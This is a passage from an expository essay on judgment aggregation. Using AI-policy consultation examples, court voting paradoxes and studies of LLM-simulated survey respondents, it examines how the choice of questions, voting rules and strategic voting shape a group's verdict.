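Outside these exceptions, every rule without a dictator has some weakness. The theorems don't rank these weaknesses, but Dietrich observes that nearly all the rules proposed are vulnerable "in different ways and to different degrees". In *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016) found a property that distinguishes some of these rules. A rule is agenda separable if, whenever an agenda consists of unrelated parts, the group can apply the rule to each part separately and combine the results. As *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out, a drafter can't influence the results of such a rule by adding unrelated questions.

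One rule that fails the test is meant to keep everyone reasonably content. For each consistent set of answers, the group counts how many of the answers each participant disagrees with and notes the highest count. It then adopts the set whose highest count is lowest. Lang and colleagues apply this rule to three people with exactly the opinions of Ana, Ben and Cleo on P, Q and C. The three people's sets of answers tie, because each differs from each of the others in two places. Then they add an unrelated question. Suppose it is whether the assistant should use emoji, and Ana and Ben say yes while Cleo says no. The added question breaks the tie and so settles the matter of therapy, because the group now adopts Cleo's opinions on P, Q and C together with a yes to emoji. That outcome differs from Ana's and Ben's answers in two places and from Cleo's in one, while every other outcome differs from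 someone's answers in at least three.

The median rule passes the test. It selects the consistent set of answers that agrees with the most individual answers, and adding the emoji question leaves the three-way tie on P, Q and C unchanged. But a drafter can still change the result by adding related questions, as in this simplified version of another example by Lang and colleagues. The central bank's board rejects "prices will rise" by two votes to one. Suppose the chair keeps that question and adds two more, on growth and on the "if" statement that links growth to prices. Three outcomes now tie, each agreeing with 5 of the 9 individual answers. Then he adds a second argument on which opinions split the same way, for example that oil will become more expensive and that prices will rise if it does. Accepting everything now agrees with 9 of the 15 individual answers, and any consistent way of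 denying that prices will rise agrees with at most 8, so the board concludes that prices will rise.

The median rule doesn't help in the satire example either. It follows the majority on every proposition whenever those majorities are consistent, as they are for each pair of A, B and E, so it gives the same three policies as before. Agenda separability protects a group against padding the ballot with irrelevant questions, but not against replacing one premise with another.

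### Opportunities, and whether to close them

These theorems prove that opportunities for manipulation exist, but not how common they are. A rule fails Dietrich's test if a change of agenda would reverse a protected judgment under even one possible combination of opinions, and that combination may be very rare in practice.

Some patterns of opinion make majority voting consistent even on an agenda that is not nested. In one such pattern, people can stand in a line so that the supporters of each proposition are all at one end. The majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle. But whether opinions have this pattern can depend on the agenda. In the satire example, the supporters of A and B fit the pattern if the camp that supports satire of both stands between the other two camps. For A and E, that camp has to stand at one end, so no single order works for all three propositions.

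Independence is also a questionable requirement. Dietrich himself saw good reasons to reject it, even apart from the impossibility results. A group that must judge every proposition separately cannot base its conclusions on the reasons it has accepted. He suggested requiring independence only for the premises and letting the group derive everything else from them.

This works if the premises are logically independent. Suppose the answers to the premises also settle everything else on the agenda, and the number of participants is odd. Dietrich proved that the premise-based procedure is then the only rule that always gives complete and consistent answers, treats all participants alike, applies the same test to every premise and never rejects a premise because it gained support. But Dietrich took the premises as given and left open how a group should determine them. In the satire example, the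 pairs A and B, A and E, and B and E all meet the proof's conditions.

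## Whether one set of premises is the right one

A premise-based vote works only after someone has chosen which propositions are the premises. If one set were correct, a drafter who used another would be making a mistake. In the satire example, three propositions could serve as premises: A allows satire of party L, B allows satire of party R, and E requires equal treatment. Voting on A and B allows satire of both parties, voting on A and E allows satire of L only, and voting on B and E allows satire of R only. A standard for correct premises helps here only if it selects one of these pairs.

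### Premises that are independent of each other

Formal work often requires premises to be logically independent, so that every combination of answers to them is consistent. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, note that earlier authors' definitions also required the answers to the premises to settle everything else, and left only one proposition as the conclusion.

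These requirements exclude some bad ballots, such as one that includes A, B and E together, or one that splits a policy C into "C or R" and "C or not R". But the pair A and B meets all three requirements, and so do the other two pairs.

Nehring used a stricter condition. As Cariani and colleagues report it, premises are "epistemically independent" when the reasons that affect people's judgment on one premise have no bearing on the others. Whether a pair of premises meets this condition depends on why people hold their views.

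Suppose their reasons concern particular parties. Some think that L's leaders receive threats and that mockery would make things worse, while others think R deserves ridicule. The point about threats bears on A but not on B. It also bears on E, because anyone who changes their mind about A but not about B must change their mind about E. Similarly, reasons about R bear on B and E but not on A, so only A and B pass.

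Now suppose the reasons are general. "Political satire is healthy" bears on both A and B, so that pair fails. "A company shouldn't take sides" bears on E but isn't a reason for or against satire itself, so A and E pass. B and E also pass, but the two passing pairs lead to opposite policies. Real voters probably have reasons of both kinds, in which case no pair passes.

### Premises that people reason from

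In applications to law and politics, Dietrich and Mongin treat a proposition as a conclusion if it commits the group to act, and as a premise if it gives a factual or moral reason. In a contract case, for example, "the defendant broke the contract" is a premise, and "the defendant owes compensation" is a conclusion because it commits the court to act. By this test, A and B are conclusions because each is about what the assistant may do, and only E could be a premise, so none of the three pairs qualifies as a set of premises. The drafter would have to look for claims underlying A and B, such as whether political jokes mislead voters, and would have many more sets to choose from.

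In *Aggregating with Reason(s)*, Cariani (2013) objects to any fixed division into premises and conclusions. He imagines three administrators at a university that is considering a basketball team, a volleyball team and a new gym. All three agree that having both teams would require the gym. The first wants both teams, so concludes that the university should buy the gym. The second wants basketball but no new gym, so rejects volleyball. The third wants volleyball but no new gym, so rejects basketball. Each question is therefore a premise for two of the administrators and a conclusion for the other.

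People who give the same answers can reason to them in different directions. Of the 340 people who would allow satire of both parties, one might start from the premises that the assistant may mock L and must treat the parties alike, and conclude that it may mock R. Another might decide separately that it may mock each party, and only then notice that this treats them alike. Their ballots are identical, so we can't tell from a count of answers whether E is a premise.

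The direction of inference matters because people can reach the same conclusion from conflicting premises. Cariani describes an investor with equal holdings in two companies. One stockbroker expects the first company's shares to rise by 10% and the second's to stay flat, and another expects the reverse. Both forecast a 5% gain for the portfolio, but each infers this from a claim the other denies, so there is some reason to doubt the shared forecast. He compares this with two people in a park who see a small figure in the distance. Both judge from its size and speed that it is a child, though one thinks it is a boy and the other a girl. Their disagreement gives no reason to doubt that it is a child, because neither inferred "child" from "boy" or "girl". The pattern of yes and no answers is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the answers must treat them alike.

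Cariani therefore proposes rules that use people's reasons as well as their answers. Under "cohesive majority", a group accepts a proposition only if more than half of its members accept it for the same reason. The table applies this rule to the satire example. People who hold a view directly, without deriving it from other propositions on the agenda, count as sharing a reason for it. The group is also assumed to accept whatever follows from what it has accepted.

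| How people reason | Accepted by a cohesive majority | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges A and B directly and works out E | A, B | Satire of both |
| Everyone judges A and E directly and works out B | A, not E | Satire of L only |
| The camp for satire of both starts from A and E, the other camps from A and B | A | Satire of L allowed, satire of R left open |

In the last row, 670 people accept B, but 340 of them derive it from equal treatment and 330 hold it directly, so neither group is a majority.

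When everyone starts from the same premises, the rule agrees with a premise-based vote on them. Cariani states this as a theorem, but it depends on the assumption about what follows. On the therapy panel, P and Q each have a cohesive majority but only Ana accepts C, so the panel reaches C only by deriving it from P and Q.

This standard lets the voters, rather than the drafter, choose the premises. But a company would have to find out how people reason as well as what they think, and it might still get no answer about R. Cohesive majority can also produce contradictions when people hold all their views directly, because it then works like ordinary majority voting. Cariani prevents this by requiring larger majorities, which leaves more questions unanswered. He doubts that his rules should be used for voting at all, and sees them as conditions under which a group that has discussed the issues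 can claim to have a reasoned view.

### Premises fixed by an authority

Courts take their premises from legal doctrine, which Dietrich and Mongin describe as a systematic version of existing case law and statutes.

An authority could settle the satire example in two ways. It could declare that permission to mock each party is a separate issue, which would make A and B the premises. Or it could decide E in advance, by requiring equal treatment by law. The only options left would then be satire of both parties or of neither, so a vote on either A or B would be enough. A and B each get 670 votes, so the assistant could mock both parties whichever question the drafter put to a vote. But 660 people reject equal treatment, and the law would overrule them before anyone voted.

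Doctrine is also less fixed than the contract example suggests. Dietrich and Mongin point out that British and American judges can revise their idea of the doctrine in light of a case. A court might find that the contract was valid and the defendant broke it, but that the defendant should pay nothing, and conclude that the doctrine needs an exception. This removes the contradiction, but the answers on contract and breach no longer determine the verdict.

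### How judges count their votes

Legal scholars and judges have argued for decades about whether a court should vote on the issues that legal doctrine identifies. A 2015 federal appeals case shows why this matters. A developer planned to build a supermarket, and sued the owner of a rival store under antitrust law for filing a series of challenges to the developer's permits. The three judges had to decide whether the developer could bring the claim and whether the right to petition the government made the rival immune.

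| Judge | Can the developer sue? | Is the rival immune? | Who should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes | Yes | No | Developer |
| Ambro | No | No | Rival |
| Greenberg | Yes | Yes | Rival |
| Majority | Yes | No | Rival |

The developer won. Ambro disagreed with his colleagues' ruling that the developer could sue, but he accepted it and then voted on immunity. He argued that a court's reasons should support its judgment. Greenberg replied that judges should count votes on the result, and that two out of three is a majority. David Post, a law professor who described the case in *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit* on The Volokh Conspiracy, knew of no other case in which judges had set out the two positions so clearly.

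Post had a stake in this question because he and Steven Salop had argued for voting by issue. In *Issues and Outcomes, Guidance, and Indeterminacy*, Post and Salop (1996) repeat their main objections to voting by outcome, that it gives limited guidance for later cases and makes the law incoherent. If a lower court learns only that the rival won, even though majorities rejected each ground for its victory, it can't tell how to decide the next case.

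Rogers (1996), in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, defends voting by outcome. He looked at more than 150 earlier Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have deferred to the majority on an issue and voted against the result of their own reasoning. Justices did so in only one, a 1971 case in which two deferred. Two later cases, in which one such vote settled the result, alarmed him. He thought the Court's authority rested on the claim that its members decide by reason, and that a justice who votes against their own reasoning gives up that claim.

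One of those two cases, *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas*, also weakens the argument from guidance. A deferring vote decided the case but did not produce a rule that later courts trusted. The Supreme Court overruled the case in 1996 and said it had always been a doubtful precedent, largely because a majority had disagreed with the leading opinion's rationale.

Kornhauser and Sager took a third position, that judges should hold a "metavote" on which procedure to use. In that vote, judges would consider whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more, whether the issues are independent, how serious the consequences are, and how the choice would affect lower courts and the court's own work. The supermarket case came close to a metavote because Fuentes sided with Ambro on the procedure in a footnote, which made the count two to one for voting by issue.

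Fuentes and Greenberg each favored the procedure that produced the outcome they thought was right. That may be a coincidence, but once judges know one another's views, a metavote is close to a second vote on the outcome. A group could reduce this problem by choosing a procedure before any case arises. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, observe that Kornhauser and Sager never specified whether a court should hold its metavote once or in every case that needs one.

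Rich and Knowlton think courts can largely avoid the choice if their judges publish separate opinions. The majority on the outcome then decides who wins, while the majorities on particular issues can still shape the law. They think this depends on how a court is designed, since Italian courts don't publish their judges' disagreements. A company could copy the practice by adopting the policy that most people want and publishing the votes on the reasons. But the assistant would keep getting requests that nobody had voted on, and the policy and the reasons might support different responses to them.

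A group may also have good grounds for not voting on reasons. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes legislators who unanimously want to protect a natural habitat. Some value its beauty, others its wildlife, its religious significance or the tourists it attracts. When they try to declare why they are protecting it, a majority rejects every wording. On what List calls the "minimal liberal" view, they should simply protect the habitat and keep their reasons private. On the "comprehensive deliberative" view, a decision is legitimate only if the group also decides on its reasons and can defend them in public. Someone who holds the minimal liberal view does not need a correct set of premises. In the satire example, they would ask people to choose among complete policies.

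### What counts as one issue

Voting by issue requires judges to know where one issue ends and the next begins. Muller finds in *The Law of Issues* that neither courts nor scholars have a clear definition of an issue. American courts need one in several areas of procedure, for example when they ask whether an earlier lawsuit has already settled a point. The US Constitution gives them a starting point for defining a "case", but nothing comparable for an "issue". Muller complains that judges simply announce an answer or appeal to all the circumstances at once.

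Ambro's partial test was to vote issue by issue when a litigant's arguments could have been separate appeals if the rules had allowed appeals before the end of a case. The test works for the right to sue and immunity, but it relies on American procedural conventions. It is unclear what a separate appeal about equal treatment of two parties would be.

What looks like one question can also contain a second. Cohen's *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* shows that in the US Supreme Court, the second question is often whether to keep an earlier decision. Suppose four of nine justices think a precedent covers the claimant's case and should stand, four think it doesn't cover the case, and one thinks it does but wants to overrule it. Five justices think the precedent applies and eight would leave it in place, but the claimant loses by five votes to four. If the ninth justice had not raised the question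 of overruling, the claimant would have won by the same margin. Cohen concludes that a justice can change the result this way without persuading any colleague, and that voting by issue doesn't avoid the problem.

He counted eleven such cases in the Court's history, besides roughly twenty paradoxes other scholars had found in cases with several issues. Friedman and Weymark (2021) divide the matter further, into whether the precedent is good law, whether it applies and whether the Court should uphold it. Courts have professional judges, centuries of practice and an authority that supplies premises, and they still disagree about how many questions a case contains.

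### An AI constitution in the role of doctrine

Companies publish constitutions or model specifications that describe how their AI systems should behave. Such a document might supply the premises for a panel's verdict, as contract law does for a court's, and it can do so when the panel is applying a rule. For example, a panel reviewing one conversation under the venting rule in Anthropic's constitution for Claude can take its two issues directly from the rule: whether the user only wanted to vent, and whether there were signs of risk.

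Ana, Ben and Cleo were instead deciding whether to have such a rule, so the rule itself couldn't supply their premises. Legislators writing a law of contract are in the same position, since they can't look up the issues in a law they have yet to write.

More general principles in the document might still help. If a company's constitution already required equal treatment of political parties, that requirement would settle E as a law would, and it would likewise overrule the 660 people who reject equal treatment. The writers of the constitution would then choose the premises instead of the drafter of the ballot. This has some advantage, because a principle is harder to tailor to one result if it covers many questions and was public before any of them arose.

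Doctrine in the contract case also links premises to the verdict in a way that many principles don't, because a defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. Votes for honesty and for kindness don't settle which should give way when they conflict. A company can also rewrite its constitution when it dislikes the conclusions its premises lead to, while a court usually has to explain why it departs from precedent.

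### A rule that works in every translation

If no set of premises is privileged, a group could look for a voting rule that makes the choice irrelevant. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder drew this idea from a debate about scientific theories. Some philosophers had proposed measuring a false theory's distance from the truth by averaging the number of basic propositions on which the two differ. In 1974 the philosopher David Miller objected that this measure changes when someone restates the theories in other basic terms. One reply is that nature makes certain properties basic. Cariani and colleagues think this may be a viable view of science, but see no reason why every group decision should have a primary formulation.

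They concede that some groups can agree on their premises. Others can't agree and have nobody with the authority to decide, and it isn't clear what an argument over the right premises would be about. They propose a condition called translation invariance for these groups, and compare it to the principle of treating all voters alike, which is usually desirable but not always.

The condition concerns complete positions, meaning consistent answers to every question. A pair of answers stands for a different position on different ballots:

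| Answers | If the questions are A and B | If the questions are A and E |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Satire of both | Satire of both |
| Yes, no | Satire of L only | Satire of L only |
| No, yes | Satire of R only | Satire of neither |
| No, no | Satire of neither | Satire of R only |

Moving from one ballot to the other swaps the last two meanings. A translation is any such reshuffling of positions. A rule is translation invariant if reshuffling every voter's position always reshuffles the group's position in the same way, so the group reaches the same policy whichever language it votes in. Premise-based majority voting is not translation invariant, since it gives three different policies in the satire example.

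With two basic propositions there are 24 translations. Each amounts to asking two of A, B and E in some order, with or without a "not", so a drafter could use any of them. With three basic propositions there are 40,320, and many produce sentences too contorted for anyone to print on a ballot. For larger agendas, translation invariance therefore requires more than protection against plausible rewordings.

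### Why the group must adopt someone's whole position

Suppose there are two positions that no voter holds, and a translation-invariant rule selects one of them. A translation that swaps these two and leaves the rest alone doesn't change any voter's position, so the rule must select the same position as before. But translation invariance requires the rule to select the other one. This is a contradiction, so whenever there are at least two positions that no voter holds, the rule must select a position that some voter holds.

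Now compare two sets of opinions that may differ widely in content but in which the same voters agree completely with one another. Some translation turns the first set into the second, so the same voters' position must win in both. The rule's choice can therefore depend only on who agrees completely with whom. If Ana and Ben agree on everything and Cleo differs from them, the rule can always choose the pair's position or always choose Cleo's, whatever those positions are.

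Cariani and colleagues call a rule "sectarian" if it divides voters into sects with identical views and adopts the views of one sect. They prove that a rule is translation invariant exactly when it is sectarian, provided there are enough possible positions.

The proof requires at least two more possible positions than voters, so that nobody holds at least two of them. Since k basic propositions allow 2ᵏ positions, the condition for n voters is 2ᵏ ≥ n + 2. Ten propositions are enough for 1,000 voters, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and twenty are enough for a million.

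Below that size, some very strange rules are translation invariant. If exactly one position has no supporters, one such rule adopts that position. Otherwise, it adopts the position of the first voter on a list. The satire example has 1,000 voters and four positions, and "satire of neither" is the only one without supporters, so this rule would forbid all satire.

Cariani and colleagues say that most examples in the literature are large enough for the theorem to apply. Their own example, a committee on Bonn and Berlin, is too small because it has three members and four positions, one fewer than the proof needs. Their better argument for ignoring the limit is that a general method must also work for larger agendas, where the theorem applies.

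### Plurality voting over whole positions

The most natural sectarian rule is plurality voting over complete positions, in which the largest sect wins. In the satire example, the sect that supports satire of both wins with 340 votes to 330 for each of the other two, whichever two questions the company asks.

The winning position has the full support of only 34% of the voters. When there are more propositions to decide, this share can be tiny. If 1,000 people's views were spread at random over the 1,024 positions that ten propositions allow, the most popular position would typically have five or six supporters, and the group would adopt it in full. Real opinions cluster more than that, but people who agree on nine of the ten propositions still count as complete opponents.

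Ties create a further difficulty. When all the voters hold different positions, a sectarian rule must pick one voter, and it must pick the same one every time because its choice cannot depend on what the positions are. If that voter swaps opinions with someone else, the result changes, even though the group holds the same opinions as before. So when the agenda is large enough, no translation-invariant rule treats all voters alike. Plurality voting does so except in a tie, which it must break with something like a fixed list of names.

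Cariani and colleagues also prove that every sectarian rule without a dictator violates independence. By a theorem of Dietrich's, such rules reward strategic voting, in which a person gives false answers to bring the group's judgment on some proposition closer to their own. Suppose 340 people favored satire of both L and R, 340 favored satire of L only and 320 favored satire of R only, and the first name on the list, which breaks the tie, belonged to the L-only camp. The assistant could then mock only L. If one member of the R-only camp claimed to favor satire of both, that position would win by 341 votes to 340, and the assistant could mock R too.

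A group with a large enough agenda therefore has to accept a dictator, strategic voting or dependence on the wording. Cariani and colleagues regard the last two as similarly bad, since people can manipulate either the choice of questions or the vote itself. Whoever writes the ballot can exploit dependence on wording, while any voter who can guess how close the result will be can vote strategically.

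### Leaving some questions open

All this assumes that the group must answer every question. If it may leave some open, it can report a tie instead of breaking it. With camps of 340, 340 and 320, the two largest camps agree that the assistant may mock L, so the group would adopt that view and leave open whether the assistant may mock R. On the therapy panel, Ana, Ben and Cleo each hold a different position, so the panel would conclude only that at least one of P and Q is true. This version of plurality voting is translation invariant and treats all voters alike.

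An even more cautious rule accepts only what every voter accepts. It also satisfies independence, and it has no dictator. In the satire example, it would accept that the assistant may mock at least one party but would not settle which one.

A court or committee can sometimes adjourn without deciding, but an assistant has to respond somehow when a user asks for a joke about R. If the verdict is open, whoever sets the assistant's default makes the decision. An open verdict is still useful, because the company can't then claim that the public chose the default.

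### Why measuring distance does not help

Plurality voting seems to waste information because it ignores how similar positions are. The median rule accounts for similarity by adopting the position with the smallest total distance from everyone's views. The distance between two positions is the number of questions on which they differ, so it depends on which questions are on the ballot. If the ballot has A and B, allowing satire of L only and allowing satire of R only differ on both questions, which puts them as far apart as possible. If it has A and E, they differ only on A. The position the median rule adopts can therefore change with the ballot.

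Cariani and colleagues prove that the only measure of distance that stays the same under every translation between sets of premises treats all pairs of different positions as equally far apart. A rule that uses this measure distinguishes only between complete agreement and any disagreement, so it again amounts to counting how many people hold each complete position.

In the satire example, if the company asks about A, B and E together, any two policies differ on exactly two of the three questions. The median rule therefore gives the same result as plurality voting, and satire of both wins. Asking every version of the question removes the drafter's influence here, but also the information about similarity between policies that made using distance attractive.

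Cariani and colleagues suggest a compromise in which plurality voting covers only the propositions relevant to a particular question. People who disagree about emoji could still belong to the same sect on satire. The result would not depend on how the drafter worded those propositions, but someone would first have to decide which ones are relevant.

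## What the drafter must know and how voters respond

In the AI tutor example, a drafter won parents access to their teenagers' conversations by asking separately whether parents are entitled to it (X) and whether teenagers would go on using the tutor openly (Y). This worked because the drafter knew how opinion divided, the participants answered honestly, and the choice of questions didn't change anyone's views. Real drafters often know less, and real participants may answer strategically or answer differently depending on the wording.

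### Finding out why people disagree

A poll that finds 80% against parental access doesn't tell the drafter whether a split will work. Either of these two publics would produce that result:

| | Accept both | Accept only X | Accept only Y | Accept neither | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents with different objections | 20% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 55% | 55% |
| Opponents who mostly doubt Y | 20% | 70% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 25% |

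In the second public, nearly all the opponents share an objection, so Y fails and parents get no access. The drafter therefore has to learn both how many people oppose the policy and why.

A drafter may need little research to predict the result of a premise vote. The result depends only on the total for each premise, so the drafter doesn't need to know which combinations of views people hold. If 55% of the public accepts a premise, a random sample of 400 people will show a majority for it about 97% of the time. A short pilot survey could test ten candidate premises at once.

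A drafter needs to know more to merge claims, because the result depends on how each person's views combine. In the earlier example of three features for an assistant, two of the five voters supported each feature, and the package of all three passed. If the same two people had supported all three, the package would have failed by three votes to two. A drafter who knows only the totals for each feature can't predict which result will occur.

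The drafter also has to think of claims that divide the opponents, and participants must agree that the policy is right if and only if both claims are true. Someone who thinks parents should have access only in an emergency can accept both X and Y and still reject the policy. If many people think like that, the drafter can still win both votes but can't say that the policy follows from what the public believes.

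### When the right ballot is hard to compute

Even a drafter who knows everyone's opinions may struggle to work out which ballot to use. De Haan (2016) studied this problem in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* for groups that use the Kemeny rule, also called the median rule. The rule selects the consistent set of answers with the fewest total disagreements with the members' answers. On the therapy panel, adopting Ana's answers to P, Q and C would produce four disagreements, two with Ben and two with Cleo. Rejecting all three propositions would produce five.

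De Haan's drafter has a list of possible questions and knows how every participant would answer each one. Some questions may have to stay on the ballot, for example because leaving them out would cause controversy. The drafter adds or deletes other questions so that the group will accept certain conclusions.

De Haan proved that deciding whether any ballot achieves this is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a problem class at least as hard as NP. A very large sudoku is a typical hard problem in NP. It can take extremely long to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. The drafter can't even check a proposed ballot quickly, because predicting the group's decision on it can require solving an NP-complete problem. The result holds even with only three voters.

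De Haan stresses that this is a worst-case result, so particular lists of questions may still be easy. The proof uses long lists of questions linked by an elaborate formula. Like the hardness of bundling, this hardness does not protect short ballots. Ten possible questions allow 1,024 different ballots, each with at most 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a laptop can try every combination.

Longer ballots wouldn't protect a company much either, because the company would have to work out the group's decision, and under the Kemeny rule that also becomes hard for long lists of linked questions. The result doesn't apply to a premise-based vote on X and Y, where the drafter only has to check whether each total is above one half.

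### Predicting opinions with language models

A drafter who wants to screen hundreds of claims could ask a language model how people would answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. The study used 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the population into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. In one method, the model played a member of a group and answered each question 20 times. In the other, it directly estimated the share of the group that would choose each answer.

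The direct estimate was closer to the real answers in 77% of cases and needed one query instead of 20. The role-played answers were far too similar to one another. Drafters who plan to split a question need only the totals, so direct estimates suit them. But the survey came out before the model's training data ended, so that data may include some of the results.

However, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A drafter who trusted simulated respondents might expect nearly everyone to accept a claim that only a narrow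 majority accepts.

Models are even worse at reproducing how people's opinions on different issues correlate. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had them answer the same questions. The simulated answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as the real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol, queried in October 2026, was the most extreme, but the researchers tested it on only one of the three surveys, and it answered all of a person's questions together.

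This error could keep the drafter from seeing that splitting a question would change the result. Suppose 60% of people accept each of two claims and the correlation between their answers is 0.15. About 40% then accept both, so a policy that needs both claims would lose a direct vote but win if people voted on each claim separately. A simulation that multiplied the correlation by 4.6 would put support for the policy at about 53%, and the drafter would see no reason to split the question. If the claims appeal to opposing parties, the simulation may instead underestimate support for the policy and show a reversal that wouldn't happen.

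Researchers can weaken these correlations by making the model answer more randomly, but then the simulated people contradict themselves. With the model Qwen, the usual remedies left answers only 33% to 59% as stable as those of real people asked again ten days later. Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values and specific disagreements with their party. On one survey, this brought Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues close to the human level. Overall errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people, and GPT-6.1-Sol improved only partially. The method also adjusts the answers to match real totals for the same questions, which a drafter with newly invented claims would have to survey people to get.

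Giving the model a person's earlier answers may help it predict that person. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes a dataset in which 2,058 people answered 500 questions, 88 of which were held back as a test. According to *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models that had the other answers got 72% of the test right, which is 88% as accurate as people are when they repeat their own answers. But the same paper notes that, across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the correlation between such models' answers and real people's averaged only about 0.2.

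A model can be accurate on average while providing little information about individuals. If 80% of people say yes to a question, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time but can't identify anyone who says no. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives the same warning about personality predictions. To build packages, a drafter would need that information about individuals. For splitting, a drafter could use a model to shorten a long list of claims and then survey a few hundred people about the best ones.

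### Voters who care only about the verdict

Ana, Ben and Cleo answered honestly about whether users should decide for themselves (P) and whether the assistant can spot risk (Q). As a result, their panel adopted a rule that both Ben and Cleo opposed. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List ask what people in this position would do if they cared only about the verdict. Their example is a university committee that must decide whether a candidate is good at teaching and at research, and so deserves a permanent job. The opinions of its three members follow the same pattern as those of the therapy panel.

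Ben accepts P, but if he votes against it, only Ana supports it and the rule fails. Cleo can do the same with Q. Only one of them has to misreport, and neither needs to know what the other will do. An extra "no" on a premise can never help pass a rule that requires both premises, so an opponent of the rule risks nothing by rejecting both.

| | Honest vote on P | Honest vote on Q | Strategic vote on P | Strategic vote on Q |
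|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | No |

When everyone votes this way, supporters of the rule accept every premise and opponents reject every premise. Each premise then gets the same number of votes as the rule would get in a direct vote, so the two procedures give the same verdict. Dietrich and List proved this for any number of premises joined by "and" or by "or". These ballots form an equilibrium because no voter can do better with a different ballot, whatever the others do. In the tutor example, X and Y would each get 20%, and the drafter would gain nothing by splitting the question.

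Their theorem covers verdicts that each person either wants or doesn't want, but strategic voting can also undo the drafter's work in the satire example. Suppose the ballot asks about satire of party L (A) and equal treatment (E). If everyone answers honestly, the assistant may mock only L. This is the worst result for the 330 people who would allow satire of R only, because they disagree with it on both parties. If they all vote for E, it passes with 670 votes. A still passes, so the assistant may mock both parties. The L-only camp can do the same when B and E are on the ballot. All three ballots then lead to satire of both parties. But a whole camp has to coordinate and see that it benefits from voting for a principle its members reject.

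Some voters care about the reasons as well. If someone wants the group to reach the right answer on each premise, perhaps because those answers will guide later decisions, they do best by voting honestly on each one. Dietrich and List call such voters "reason-oriented" and those who care only about the verdict "outcome-oriented". Advocates of deliberative democracy often expect voters to be reason-oriented, while economists often expect them to be outcome-oriented. Dietrich and List treat which kind a given setting produces as an empirical question. A voter may also believe a claim without wanting the group to accept it. In their example, the owner of an oil company may believe that emissions cause global warming but want a committee to deny it, because taxes will rise if the committee agrees.

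A different voting rule won't remove the opportunity to misreport. Dietrich and List proved this for any agenda that includes the premises, the conclusion and the link between them. If a rule always gives complete and consistent answers and can accept or reject each proposition, it is open to misreporting unless one person decides everything. A direct vote on the conclusion avoids the problem because it gives no answers on the premises. De Haan proved that finding a beneficial lie under the Kemeny rule is as hard, in the worst case, as finding a beneficial ballot, whereas Ben can see his immediately under the premise-based procedure.

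### Why a large consultation may get honest answers

Ben knows that his vote on P will help settle the therapy rule. In a large consultation, a participant might see claim X in a long list of statements without knowing that the company will use the answers to decide about parental access. An opponent of access who doesn't know this has no reason to vote against X.

Participants also need to know how the company will combine the answers. When premises are joined by "and" or "or", a strategic voter can answer every premise the way they would answer the conclusion. That doesn't work for a premise such as equal treatment in the satire example, because its effect on the conclusion depends on the answer to the other question.

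Even participants who understand the procedure have little to gain by misreporting. Suppose 1,001 people vote on X and each has a 55% chance of accepting it. Any one person's vote has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of deciding the result. Someone who even slightly dislikes giving a false answer will probably answer honestly.

An organized campaign could still change the result, because the drafter's margins may be thin. In the tutor example, X and Y both fail if slightly more than one in seven opponents of parental access reject both claims whatever they believe. Larger margins are harder to overturn. In the earlier case of five independent premises with 80% support each, nearly two thirds of the policy's opponents would have to reject every premise to stop it. A drafter who fears such a campaign has a reason not to announce how the answers will be combined.

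### Answers that depend on the question

Honest participants may still answer differently when a drafter splits a question. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people tend to judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen, which is now known as the unpacking effect. The probabilities people assign to the separate parts often add up to more than the one they assign to the whole. In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found a similar effect when people judged importance. After one consideration was split into several, people gave the parts more total weight than they had given the original.

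Unpacking could work against a drafter. In the voice-cloning example, the claims about fraud and about actors' jobs each get 45% and fail. If asking about each danger separately makes it seem more likely, both claims could rise above 50% and the restriction would pass. In other cases, splitting a consideration might help the drafter, since asking three questions about parents' rights and only one about teenagers' privacy could make parents' rights seem more important. But these psychologists studied estimates of probability and importance, so the size of any effect on yes-or-no votes about AI policy is uncertain.

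Wording can also change which procedure people think is right. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, showed people the opinions of seven experts about an employee. In one experiment, four experts thought the employee was competent and four thought he was motivated, but only two thought he was both. Participants read one argument for counting the votes on each trait and another for counting the experts who accepted both, then decided whether the employee was "competent and motivated". Later they answered the same questionnaire with the traits worded as "incompetent" and "unmotivated". A second experiment, with different participants, used "or" instead of "and".

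| Experiment | Participants | Experts' opinions | Accepted the favorable verdict | Accepted the unfavorable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 260 | 4 of 7 for each trait, 2 of 7 for both | 61% | 45% |
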